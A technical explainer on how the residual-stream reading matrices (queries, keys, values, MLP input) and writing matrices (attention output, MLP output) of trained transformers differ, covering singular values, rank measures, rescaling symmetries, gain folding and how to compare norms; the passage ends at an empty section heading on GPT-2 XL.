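# Differences between the weight matrices that read from and write to the residual stream in trained transformers

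## Which matrices read from the residual stream and which write to it

A transformer is the neural network architecture behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of identically built blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately. Each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial embedding plus all the updates so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through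 it.

A layer "reads" from the residual stream when it multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix to get its input, and "writes" to the stream when it multiplies its result by another matrix and adds the product back. Most of a transformer's weights belong to one of these two groups of matrices. Both groups start as random numbers, and several studies since 2023 report that they differ after training.

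### One token through one block

GPT-2 small, for example, has a residual stream of width $d = 768$. Let $x_i$ be the stream at token $i$ as it enters a block.

The block first makes a normalised copy, $\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{Norm}(x_i)$. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Before the gain and bias are applied, every vector has length $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that early transformers normalised at the output of each layer, while modern ones consistently normalise before the layer, which is called pre-norm.

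Pre-norm transformers normalize the residual stream before each reading matrix, so the matrix receives inputs of a standard size, up to the learned gain, however large the stream has grown. They add the outputs of writing matrices to the stream without normalizing them.

Attention comes next. Each of the $H = 12$ heads works in a small space of $d_h = d/H = 64$ coordinates and computes a query, a key and a value:

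$$q_i = W_Q \hat{x}_i, \qquad k_j = W_K \hat{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V \hat{x}_j .$$

The query of token $i$ meets the keys of all tokens $j \le i$, and a softmax turns the products $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, and $W_O$ carries the average back to the width of the stream. Summing over heads $h$ gives the first residual update:

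$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{(h)}\, W_V^{(h)} \hat{x}_j .$$

The MLP then normalises the updated stream and makes the second update:

$$x_i'' = x_i' + W_{\text{out}}\, \phi\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\, \mathrm{Norm}(x_i')\right).$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each of $d_{\text{ff}} = 3072$ hidden units, the neurons, one at a time. The vector $x_i''$ enters the next block. (These equations leave out the bias vectors. GPT-2 has them, and many later models do not.)

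| Matrix | Shape | In GPT-2 small | Role | Side in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ (one head) | $d_h \times d$ | 64 × 768 | reads | input |
| $W_O$ (one head) | $d \times d_h$ | 768 × 64 | writes | output |
| $W_{\text{in}}$ | $d_{\text{ff}} \times d$ | 3072 × 768 | reads | input |
| $W_{\text{gate}}$ (gated MLPs only) | $d_{\text{ff}} \times d$ | none | reads | input |
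| $W_{\text{out}}$ | $d \times d_{\text{ff}}$ | 768 × 3072 | writes | output |

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are also called $W_1$ and $W_2$, or the up-projection and down-projection. Software usually stacks the matrices of a layer's heads, so $W_O$ is a single 768 × 768 matrix. GPT-2 implementations also combine $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ into one matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the stacked form and the sum over heads give the same output.

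The token embedding matrix also writes to the residual stream, before the first block. The unembedding matrix reads from the stream after the last block and turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The Llama and Qwen families, among others, use a gated MLP, which has two reading matrices in place of one. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, write out the common version. With $\hat{x}' = \mathrm{Norm}(x')$, the MLP adds

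$$W_{\text{out}} \left( \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, \hat{x}') \odot W_{\text{in}}\, \hat{x}' \right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is $z$ times the logistic function of $z$. The gate controls how much of each entry of $W_{\text{in}}\hat{x}'$ gets through. Labels need checking here. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, put the nonlinearity on the up-projection and leave the gate linear, so "gate" in one paper may play the part of "up" in another.

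### Singular values, norms and two kinds of rank

Nearly every comparison between reading and writing matrices starts from the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as $W = U S V^\top$. The columns $v_k$ of $V$ (the right singular vectors) are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the columns $u_k$ of $U$ (the left singular vectors) are the same in the output space. The diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, which together form the matrix's spectrum. Since $W v_k = \sigma_k u_k$, an input along $v_k$ comes out along $u_k$, scaled by $\sigma_k$.

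A 2 × 2 matrix shows all of it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ maps to $\sqrt{8} \times (1, 0)$, and the perpendicular input $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ maps to $\sqrt{2} \times (0, 1)$, so the singular values are $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, $\sqrt{4 + 4 + 1 + 1} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The squared singular values also sum to $8 + 2 = 10$.

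The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the largest squared singular value. Here it is $10/8 = 1.25$. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) prove in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that the stable rank of any nonzero matrix lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

The effective rank starts from the singular values themselves, without squaring. Scale them to sum to one, $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, and take the exponential of their entropy:

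$$\mathrm{erank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

In the example, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so the entropy is 0.637 and the effective rank is 1.89. The effective rank ranges from 1, when a matrix has a single nonzero singular value, to the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions, when all singular values are equal.

Doubling every entry of $W$ doubles its Frobenius norm but changes neither rank measure. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, therefore report both a norm, which measures the scale of a matrix, and an effective rank, which measures how that scale is spread over directions.

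Stable rank and effective rank can differ greatly. Suppose a head's matrix has one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1. Its stable rank is $163/100 = 1.63$, while its effective rank is about 53. Stable rank mostly reflects how much the largest singular value exceeds the others, while effective rank gives weight to the smaller ones. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, prefer effective rank because stable rank can stay near one when a single singular value is much larger than the rest, even if many other directions are still active. A finding that writing matrices have "lower rank" than reading matrices therefore means little unless one knows which measure was used. The name doesn't always identify the measure, since some texts use "effective rank" or "numerical rank" for what Ipsen and Saibaba call stable rank.

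Removing a column from a matrix can raise its stable rank, although it can't raise its ordinary rank. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 1 and 3 has stable rank $12/9 \approx 1.33$, but without its last column it has stable rank 3. GPT-2's fused query-key-value matrix can therefore have a lower stable rank than one of its three parts, so the fused and split matrices need separate figures.

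### Which singular vectors one can compare across layers

A reading matrix takes its input from the residual stream, so its right singular vectors have $d$ entries and are directions in the stream. The matrix responds most strongly to the first of these directions. A writing matrix adds its output to the stream, so its left singular vectors are the stream directions, and the first is the direction along which the matrix can add the most for an input of given length. Comparing a reading matrix with a writing matrix therefore means comparing the right singular vectors of the reading matrix with the left singular vectors of the writing matrix. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tabulates the cosine between each such pair.

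The other side of each matrix lies in a space that only one head or one MLP uses. Someone could rotate the 64 value coordinates of a head inside $W_V$ and undo the rotation inside $W_O$, and the head would still add the same vectors to the stream. The singular vectors on that side would change, so a resemblance between those of two different heads has no meaning. MLP neurons do not allow such rotations, because $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, but neuron 5 in one layer still has no connection with neuron 5 in the next. One can instead compare each neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, because both are stream vectors.

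Elhage and colleagues point out that, setting normalisation aside, the residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating all the matrices that read from or write to it together leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But this rotation preserves the angles between the matrices' stream-side vectors.

Principal angles measure how closely two whole subspaces align. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are the top $k$ stream-side singular vectors of two matrices, the singular values of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces those vectors span. The cosines are all one if the subspaces coincide and all zero if they are perpendicular. An observed overlap should be compared with a baseline, because even unrelated subspaces overlap a little. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) gives the expected mean squared cosine for independent random subspaces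 as $k/d$, which is 0.083 for $k = 64$ in GPT-2 small.

The side of a matrix that connects to the stream also determines which stream directions it cannot read or write. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a matrix read-blind to the stream directions in its right null space, which it maps to zero or nearly zero, and write-blind to those in its left null space, where it can add nothing. The value matrix of one GPT-2 head is 64 × 768, so its right null space has at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the head's output can span no more than 64.

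All of this assumes column vectors, with the matrix on the left, as in $Wx$. Much code and many papers use row vectors and write $xW$, which transposes every matrix and swaps left and right singular vectors. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a study of small networks that generalise long after memorising their training data, uses row vectors, so it takes the left singular vectors of reading matrices and the right singular vectors of writing matrices. The geometry is the same under both conventions. A wrongly transposed matrix is easy to miss because the stacked $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ of GPT-2 small are all 768 × 768, so it still fits. Wang's loading code guards against this error by checking the products of the matrices against those of TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library.

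### Where $W_V$ belongs

By the plain test of where its input comes from, $W_V$ is a reading matrix. It multiplies the same normalised stream as $W_Q$ and $W_K$. What happens to its output is another matter. Queries and keys end up as attention weights, which settle how much each earlier token contributes. Values pass through nothing but a weighted average before they reach $W_O$, and averaging over tokens commutes with multiplying each token's vector by a matrix. The two matrices therefore collapse into one linear map from stream to stream, the OV product $W_O W_V$, of shape $d \times d$ and rank at most $d_h$. (Row-vector papers write it $W_V W_O$, and Wang, who stores all four matrices as $d \times d_h$, writes $W_O W_V^\top$. It is the same map.)

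The model's output depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through their product. Scale or structure can move from one matrix to the other without changing what the model computes, so a measured difference between $W_V$ and $W_O$ may partly reflect how training happened to split the product.

Studies group $W_V$ with different matrices. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count it as a reading matrix, but note that it determines which information an attention layer passes on, while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where attention goes. Staats and colleagues also discuss it with $W_Q$ and $W_K$, as the matrices directly involved in attention. Garbers and Oh analyse the fused query-key-value matrix as a whole and concede in a footnote that this is a limitation, because $W_V$ functions more like $W_O$. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists $W_Q$, $W_K$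 and the MLP input matrix as the reading group, with no mention of $W_V$. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats $W_V$ and $W_O$ as the reading and writing halves of a single circuit.

Ruscio and Thompson sort the matrices into three tiers: direct reads ($W_Q$ and $W_K$), internal reads ($W_V$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$), and writes ($W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$). They call the second tier internal because what these matrices extract returns to the stream only through a further output matrix. This is probably the most useful of the schemes, since anyone can merge the tiers afterwards, whereas an average over a fused matrix is hard to separate into its parts. Two papers' averages for "reading matrices" may cover different matrices.

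### The differences that researchers report

The reported differences concern norm, spectrum and the direction of updates. The work on norm goes back to Conjecture's claim that the norms of writing matrices grow from the first block to the last while those of reading matrices do not. For the spectrum, Staats and colleagues test which matrices have singular values that depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution expected of a large matrix with independent random entries. Ruscio and Thompson study updates by subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's and measuring which parts of the stream the difference is concentrated in. All three differences matter for understanding a model from its weights without running it. Someone who ranks heads by the size of $W_O$, or takes the top singular vectors of a matrix to be its most important features, assumes that size and spectrum mean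 the same thing in both groups and at every depth. If they do not, the ranking may reflect the initial scale of the weights or an effect of the optimiser instead of anything the model has learned. Ruscio and Thompson add that model editing, model merging and the placement of adapters (small trainable additions to a frozen model) all rely on assumptions about which weights hold knowledge and behaviour.

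## Making the norms of different matrices comparable

Doubling every entry of one head's $W_Q$ and halving every entry of its $W_K$ doubles the length of the queries and halves the length of the keys. Every product $q_i \cdot k_j$ stays the same, so the model gives the same output on every input. But the Frobenius norm of $W_Q$ has doubled, so a ranking of heads by that norm can differ between two models that compute the same function.

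A rescaling symmetry is a change of scale in two or more matrices that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Transformers have several, and the architecture determines which ones apply. Anyone who compares the norms of reading and writing matrices has to undo these rescalings or measure something they do not affect.

### Trades of scale within a layer

For queries and keys, take any number $c > 0$ and replace $W_Q$ with $cW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $c^{-1}W_K$:

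$$(c\,W_Q \hat{x}_i) \cdot (c^{-1} W_K \hat{x}_j) = (W_Q \hat{x}_i) \cdot (W_K \hat{x}_j).$$

The inputs to the softmax are unchanged. Each head can have its own $c$, and any query and key biases are scaled by the same factors as their matrices. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, checks the variants in newer models. Rotary position embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the scale factors still cancel. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the heads in a group must also share one $c$.

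Values and outputs work the same way. The attention weights do not depend on $W_V$, so a factor in $W_V$ passes through the weighted average and $W_O$ can cancel it:

$$c^{-1} W_O \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, c\,W_V \hat{x}_j = W_O \sum_{j} a_{ij} W_V \hat{x}_j .$$

The value bias takes the factor $c$, and the output bias stays as it is.

According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $G$ can replace the scalar $c$. Changing $W_V$ to $G W_V$ and $W_O$ to $W_O G^{-1}$ leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged. Queries and keys have a corresponding symmetry, which rotary embeddings restrict. A suitable $G$ makes all 64 singular values of a GPT-2 head's $W_V$ equal and moves their variation into $W_O$. The spectrum of $W_V$ therefore depends on how training split the product between the two matrices, just as its norm does.

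In the MLP, the activation function determines whether weights can be rescaled between $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ without changing the output. ReLU, which returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any $c > 0$. One can therefore multiply row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and its bias by a positive factor $c_j$ and divide column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ by $c_j$, with a different factor for every neuron.

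GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so doubling a neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and halving its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ changes the function. A neuron with input 1 outputs 0.841. Doubling the row raises the output to $\mathrm{GELU}(2) = 1.954$, and halving the column brings the effective value to 0.977, which is 16% too high. At input −1, the effective value moves from −0.159 to −0.023.

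In the gated MLP of Llama-style models, known as SwiGLU, scale can be moved exactly only between $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. Each hidden unit's value is linear in $W_{\text{in}}$, but the gate passes through SiLU, which is nonlinear like GELU, so $W_{\text{gate}}$ has to stay fixed. The norm of $W_{\text{in}}$ in a Llama model can therefore take any value without changing the function, as long as $W_{\text{out}}$ is rescaled to compensate, whereas in GPT-2 the function determines the norm, apart from the gain of the preceding normalisation layer.

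Kim tested these claims using the gradients. If a rescaling preserves the function, it must multiply the gradient norms of the two matrices by exactly $1/c$ and $c$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exact pairs matched this prediction to within about 0.02%, while the GELU pairs were off by 1% to 20%.

Trained models drift along these symmetries. Kim measures the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two norms of a pair, which is zero when they are equal. In the most uneven layer of GPT-2 small, this log ratio is 0.221 for queries and keys (a factor of 1.25) and 0.931 for values and outputs (a factor of 2.5). In Pythia 410M, the query and key norms start out nearly equal and end up to a factor of about 6 apart in the deep layers. In Pythia 1B, the log ratio stays within 0.04. If the norm of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ in Pythia 410M changes with depth, at least part of that change therefore comes from how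 the model splits the product between the two matrices.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that a suitable choice of the scale factor $c$ for each head can put the heads in any order when they are ranked by the gradient norms of a pair. The same is true of weight norms, since $\|cW_Q\| = c\|W_Q\|$. One experiment compared two versions of ELECTRA, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The versions were related by query-key rescaling and made identical predictions. Kim then pruned the 22 heads with the smallest gradient norms from each. The two lists of pruned heads differed in four heads, and accuracy was 50.92% for one version and 94.84% for the other.

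### One scale shared by everything that writes

Another symmetry runs through the whole model. Choose $s > 0$ and multiply the token embeddings, any position embeddings, every $W_O$, every $W_{\text{out}}$ and all the output biases by $s$. The stream now starts at $s$ times its old value. Suppose it still equals $sx$ when it reaches some layer. Normalisation divides by the size of its input, so

$$\mathrm{Norm}(sx) = \mathrm{Norm}(x),$$

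and the reading matrices receive exactly what they received before. The layer computes the same result, the rescaled writing matrix turns it into $s\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$, and the stream leaves as $sx + s\Delta = s(x + \Delta)$. The same holds at every later layer, and the last normalisation, just before the unembedding, removes the factor.

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proves the invariance to input scale used in this argument. The invariance is slightly inexact in software because normalisation layers add a small constant to the variance before dividing ($10^{-5}$ in GPT-2). Stream entries with a standard deviation of 0.02 have a variance of $4 \times 10^{-4}$, forty times the constant. Scaling by $s = 0.1$ reduces the variance to $4 \times 10^{-6}$, below the constant, and the normalised vector then has roughly half its proper length. Kim's gradient paper omits this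 symmetry from its tests for such reasons.

Scaling the weight matrices is a symmetry only if the embeddings are scaled too. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that scaling the weight matrices alone changes the size of the updates relative to the residual stream they are added to.

Many models, GPT-2 among them, tie their embeddings, meaning that one matrix $W_E$ serves as both embedding and unembedding. The factor $s$ then also multiplies the output scores. To cancel it, the gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ of the final normalisation layer must absorb $1/s$. Write $\bar{x}$ for the normalised stream before gain and bias, and let the columns of $W_E$ be the token embeddings. Then

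$$(sW_E)^\top \left( \tfrac{1}{s}\gamma \odot \bar{x} + \tfrac{1}{s}\beta \right) = W_E^\top \left( \gamma \odot \bar{x} + \beta \right).$$

This change multiplies all the writing norms by the same factor and leaves the reading norms unchanged. The overall ratio of writing norms to reading norms can therefore take any value for the same function, so we can't infer anything about what a model computes from the fact that its writing matrices are smaller than its reading matrices.

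Rescaling by $s$ does not change the ratios among the matrices that write to the stream. If $W_{\text{out}}$ in block 20 is three times as large as in block 2, it stays three times as large for every $s$, and its size relative to the embeddings also stays the same. These relative sizes across depth are more informative to measure than the absolute sizes. *u-μP* (2024), a paper on choosing weight scales and learning rates, similarly shows that the stream of a pre-norm network can be rescaled after every layer without changing the output, as long as the next update is scaled to match.

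Training can also move a model along this symmetry. *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) gave the weight matrices extra factors that the optimiser could adjust freely. The updates to the stream then kept growing during training, and the ratio of the query factor to the key factor drifted while their product stayed steady. Such drift led to large activations and eventually to divergence or invalid numbers. A small weight decay (a steady shrinking of parameters towards zero) on the new factors stopped the drift. The paper argues that in standard training, weight decay on the matrices themselves holds their scale at a level that depends on the learning rate and the decay strength.

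All of this assumes pre-norm blocks. Some architectures normalise a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so that the update is $\mathrm{Norm}(f(x))$. As *Function-Space Learning Rates* (2025) points out, the initial size of the update is then the same however one initialises the weights of $f$. In such a model even the depth profile of the writing norms is arbitrary, because each layer's writing matrix can be rescaled without changing the update. The gain of the output normalisation sets the size of the update, so one should compare the gains instead.

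### Folding the gain into the reading matrices

Reading matrices have a free scale of their own, which they share with the normalisation layer in front of them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) splits LayerNorm into four steps. The last two, multiplying by the gain and adding the bias, are the same for every token, so one can merge them into the matrix $W$ and bias $b$ that follow:

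$$W(\gamma \odot \bar{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\bar{x} + (W\beta + b).$$

Gain folding replaces each matrix $W$ that reads from a normalization layer with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the layer's gain. Without folding, halving $\gamma_i$ and the bias $\beta_i$ and doubling column $i$ of every such matrix would change the norms of these matrices but not the model's output. The folded matrices stay the same under that change.

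If $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W$, the squared folded norm is $\sum_i \gamma_i^2 \|w_i\|^2$. A matrix whose two columns have norms 3 and 4 has a raw norm of 5. With gains of 0.5 and 0.1, its folded norm is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 1.55$. With gains of 2 and 0.1, it is about 6.0. The larger column contributes little in both cases because its gain is small.

Velikanov and colleagues observe that RMSNorm gains multiply the columns of the next matrix, and that standard practice applies weight decay to matrices but not to gains. Training can thus keep a reading matrix small while its gain grows. Reading norms that look flat across depth may therefore rise or fall once the gains are folded into the matrices.

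One gain vector scales the input to $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in a block, and a second scales the input to $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$. In a pre-norm model, no gain scales the output of the writing matrices, so folding the gains into the weights changes only the norms of the reading matrices.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. The matrix $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, does this to any vector it multiplies. Since $\bar{x}$ already has mean zero, $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C$ gives the same outputs as $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ but drops the response to $\mathbf{1}$, a direction that never occurs in the input. Ferrando and colleagues put the gain matrix to the left of the centring matrix, which is right for column vectors, but their folding formula uses row vectors, so the centring matrix has to be on the left.

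Writing matrices also need centring. Every LayerNorm discards the component of the residual stream along $\mathbf{1}$, so anything a writing matrix adds in that direction has no effect. Replacing $W_O$ with $C W_O$ removes that component from the matrix's output. Once both groups are centred, their norms measure only the components that can reach a reading matrix. This centring does not apply to models with RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

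Folding cannot remove the division by the size of the stream, which varies from token to token. Elhage and colleagues say that layer normalisation merges into adjacent weights only up to a variable scaling. An update of length 5 changes a stream of length 50 by a tenth and a stream of length 500 by a hundredth, so two writing matrices with equal norms can have different effects on later layers.

Some newer models also normalise the queries and keys before multiplying them. Kim's trajectory paper describes this as removing the free scale between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but it makes the norms less meaningful. Doubling $W_Q$ now has no effect even without halving $W_K$ to compensate, so each matrix has its own free scale and the norm of their product is arbitrary too. When each head is normalised separately, it has its own two free scales, but when all heads are normalised together, they share these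 scales and the ratios between heads remain meaningful.

The strength of attention then depends on the gains of the query and key normalisation. With 64 coordinates per head and RMSNorm gains of 1, queries and keys both have length 8, so $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ cannot exceed $64/8 = 8$. Larger gains raise that limit, and the gains are the quantity to report.

### Single matrices or products

For attention, the cleanest way to remove the trades within a layer is to measure the OV product for values and outputs, and the QK product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines the attention scores, for queries and keys. Any $c$ or $G$ cancels inside these products. Kim's gradient paper concludes that a measurement on one factor alone describes how the model happens to represent a head, not the head itself.

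One need not build the full $d \times d$ products. The identity

$$\|W_O W_V\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big( (W_O^\top W_O)(W_V W_V^\top) \big)$$

needs only $d_h \times d_h$ matrices, and the same trick works for $W_Q^\top W_K$. Gains and centring go into the factors first.

The OV product combines a reading matrix with a writing matrix, so its norm cannot show which of the two is large. But a trained model's function doesn't determine this either, because the split between the two matrices is arbitrary. Separate numbers can still be obtained by balancing the pair, as Kim does by choosing $c$ so that both matrices have norm $\sqrt{\|W_V\|_F \|W_O\|_F}$. This makes numbers from different models comparable, but it erases any difference between the two matrices' norms. It also fixes only the scalar $c$ and leaves the general $G$ free.

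MLPs with ReLU or SwiGLU have no such product, because a nonlinearity or a gate sits between the two matrices. For each neuron, one can instead multiply the norm of its folded row of $W_{\text{in}}$ by the norm of its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and $c_j$ does not affect the result. With GELU, one can use the norms of the individual matrices.

The root-mean-square entry, $\|W\|_F$ divided by the square root of the number of entries, corrects for differences in matrix size. A matrix with four times as many entries of the same typical size has twice the Frobenius norm, so $W_{\text{in}}$ looks twice as large as $W_Q$ only because it has more entries. Grouped-query attention creates the same problem because $W_K$ has fewer rows than $W_Q$. In a survey of public models, Kim corrects for this by subtracting $\frac{1}{2}\ln(n_A/n_B)$ from the log ratio, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of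 entries in the two matrices. This correction does not remove any of the rescaling symmetries.

| Measure | What no longer affects it | What still does |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Frobenius norm | nothing | shape, gains, all rescaling symmetries |
| Root-mean-square entry | shape | gains, all rescaling symmetries |
| Folded norm | gains | shape, trades within a layer, joint scale $s$ (writers) |
| Norm of the folded QK product | gains, query-key trades | query-key normalisation, if present |
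| Norm of the folded OV product | gains, value-output trades | joint scale $s$ |
| Folded OV norm relative to its mean over layers | gains, value-output trades, joint scale $s$ | size of the stream at each depth |

In a pre-norm model without query-key normalisation, the function the model computes determines the absolute scale of the folded QK product and, with GELU, of the folded $W_{\text{in}}$. But for matrices that write to the residual stream, it determines only their scale relative to one another. Composition scores avoid this difference by dividing the norm of a reader-writer product by the norms of the reader and the writer, which removes scale.

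Raw norms remain the right choice for questions about training, because they affect the optimiser's updates. In the trajectory paper, Kim took the released GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, divided every $W_Q$ by 8 and multiplied every $W_K$ by 8, which left the model's predictions unchanged. Kim then trained the edited model, the unedited model and a version with balanced pairs on the same data for 200 AdamW updates. After training, the edited model's most likely next token differed from the balanced model's at 7.3% of held-out positions, compared with 0.65% for the unedited model.

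### The gap that exists before training

Garbers and Oh train a model the size of GPT-2 medium, with 24 blocks, $d = 1024$ and 16 heads of 64 coordinates. In their standard setting, they draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02 and then apply GPT-2's residual scaling, which divides the writing matrices by the square root of the number of residual updates. Each block makes two updates, for a total of 48, so the writing matrices start with a standard deviation of $0.02/\sqrt{48} \approx 0.0029$.

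An $m \times n$ matrix of independent entries with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected squared norm of $mn\sigma^2$. With a million entries or more, the actual norm falls within about 0.1% of $\sigma\sqrt{mn}$, so one can calculate the norm at initialization without a checkpoint.

| Quantity | Shape | Initial Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, all heads | 1024 × 1024 | 20.5 |
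| The three fused | 3072 × 1024 | 35.5 |
| $W_O$, all heads | 1024 × 1024 | 3.0 |
| $W_{\text{in}}$ | 4096 × 1024 | 41.0 |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | 1024 × 4096 | 5.9 |
| QK product, one head | 1024 × 1024 | 3.3 |
| OV product, one head | 1024 × 1024 | 0.47 |

Before the first training step, the norms of the reading matrices are $\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$ times those of writing matrices of the same shape. Comparing root-mean-square entries instead leaves the same gap (0.02 against 0.0029), and so does folding in the gains, because they start at 1. The gap also carries over to the products, because the OV product contains one scaled-down factor and the QK product contains none.

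Joint scaling removes the sevenfold gap between the norms of the reading and writing matrices. It multiplies the embeddings and all writing matrices by $\sqrt{48}$, and divides the final gain and bias by the same number if the embeddings are tied. $W_O$ then has a norm of 20.5 and $W_{\text{out}}$ a norm of 41, exactly matching their reading counterparts, and the model still computes the same function. The gap was therefore due to an arbitrary choice of scale.

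Comparing the writing matrices' output with the residual stream is more informative. Token and position embeddings with entries of standard deviation 0.02 sum to a vector of length about 0.9. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its first attention update is the sum of all 16 OV products applied to its normalised vector. This update has a typical length of 1.9. The "small" writing matrices thus produce an update about twice as long as the vector it is added to, and this ratio is the same for every $s$.

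A trained norm is hard to interpret without its starting value. If a trained $W_O$ in this model has norm 12 and the $W_Q$ in the same block has norm 24, the reading matrix is still larger, but $W_O$ has quadrupled while $W_Q$ has grown by 17%. The same initialization recipe would start the value-output pairs of the 12-block GPT-2 small at a log ratio of $\ln\sqrt{24} \approx 1.59$, well above the maximum of 0.931 that Kim measured in the released model. A separate test is needed to determine whether such initial differences survive training.

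### Checklist for comparing norms

1. Look up where the model normalises, whether it uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, whether it normalises queries and keys, which activation function its MLPs have, and whether it ties its embeddings.
2. Split fused matrices and separate the heads.
3. Fold the gains into the reading matrices. With LayerNorm, centre both groups.
4. For attention, use the norms of the QK and OV products. For ReLU and SwiGLU MLPs, multiply the two norms of each neuron.
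5. Compare matrices of different shapes by their root-mean-square entries.
6. Report writing norms relative to each other or to the embeddings, never as an absolute ratio to reading norms.
7. Calculate the initial value of every quantity and give it next to the trained one.
8. Test the procedure on a rescaled copy of the model. Apply random factors to the pairs that allow it, confirm that the output scores agree up to rounding error, and run the measurement again. If the result changes, it depends on the arbitrary split.

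## Measuring how norms change with depth

In January 2023, Conjecture plotted the norm of each type of weight matrix against block number for the four sizes of GPT-2. The norms of $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ rose with depth. The norms of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ either stayed level or started very high, dropped quickly and then levelled off.

GPT-2 small and medium have much larger weights than GPT-2 large and XL, and the norms of their writing matrices grow far more with depth. Conjecture published curves without fitted slopes, so the size of the difference in growth is uncertain.

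Conjecture also doesn't mention folding the normalisation layers' gains into the reading matrices, which could change the results. In block 5 of GPT-2 medium, the LayerNorm gains cluster around 0.45, so folding them in would roughly halve the norms of the reading matrices there.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports the norms of the QK and OV products for attention in GPT-2 small. The norm of the QK product is large in the first block and then falls with depth, while the norm of the OV product gradually rises. None of the rescaling symmetries can produce these trends, so in this one model they are properties of the function the model computes. But the rise in the OV product could come from $W_V$, $W_O$ or both.

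### Growth of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL

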